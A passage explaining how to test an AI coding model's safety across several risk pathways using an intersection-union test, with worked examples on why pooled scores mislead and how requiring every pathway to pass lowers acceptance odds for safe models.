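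In the 1982 version of *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger studied this problem for manufactured products. He proposed testing each measure individually and accepting the product only if it passes every test. He showed that this keeps the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad product, at exactly the chosen level. Under his assumptions, it also minimises the producer's risk of a good product being rejected.

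Unlike the union-intersection method, this one doesn't need a stricter cutoff for each test. If the model is unsafe, at least one pathway, say B, is over its limit. The company can wrongly accept the model only if B passes its test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Requiring A to pass as well can't make a wrong acceptance more likely.

A pooled score would not give the same protection. Suppose positive z-scores now count as evidence that a rate is within its limit, and a pathway passes if its score is above 1.645, the one-sided cutoff for 5 percent. If A scores 3.5 and B scores 0.2, a common way of combining them gives (3.5 + 0.2)/√2, or about 2.6. The pooled score is above the cutoff, even though the company has almost no evidence that B is within its limit.

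Rejecting the hypothesis that both pathways are over their limits would show only that at least one is within its limit, which is a disjunctive safety claim. That would also not be enough, because either pathway in the coding model can cause damage by itself. The company needs a passing result for each.

Requiring every pathway to pass can make a safe model likely to fail. If each safe pathway has an 80 percent chance of passing its test and the tests are independent, two safe pathways both pass 64 percent of the time, and twenty all pass only about 1 percent of the time. For a safe model with twenty pathways to have an 80 percent chance of acceptance, each pathway would need about a 98.9 percent chance of passing. Reaching that level usually requires many more runs per pathway, or a model whose rates are far below the limits.

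An untested pathway can't pass. If the company has tested only A, it can't reject the hypothesis that A or B is over its limit, even with a perfect score on A.
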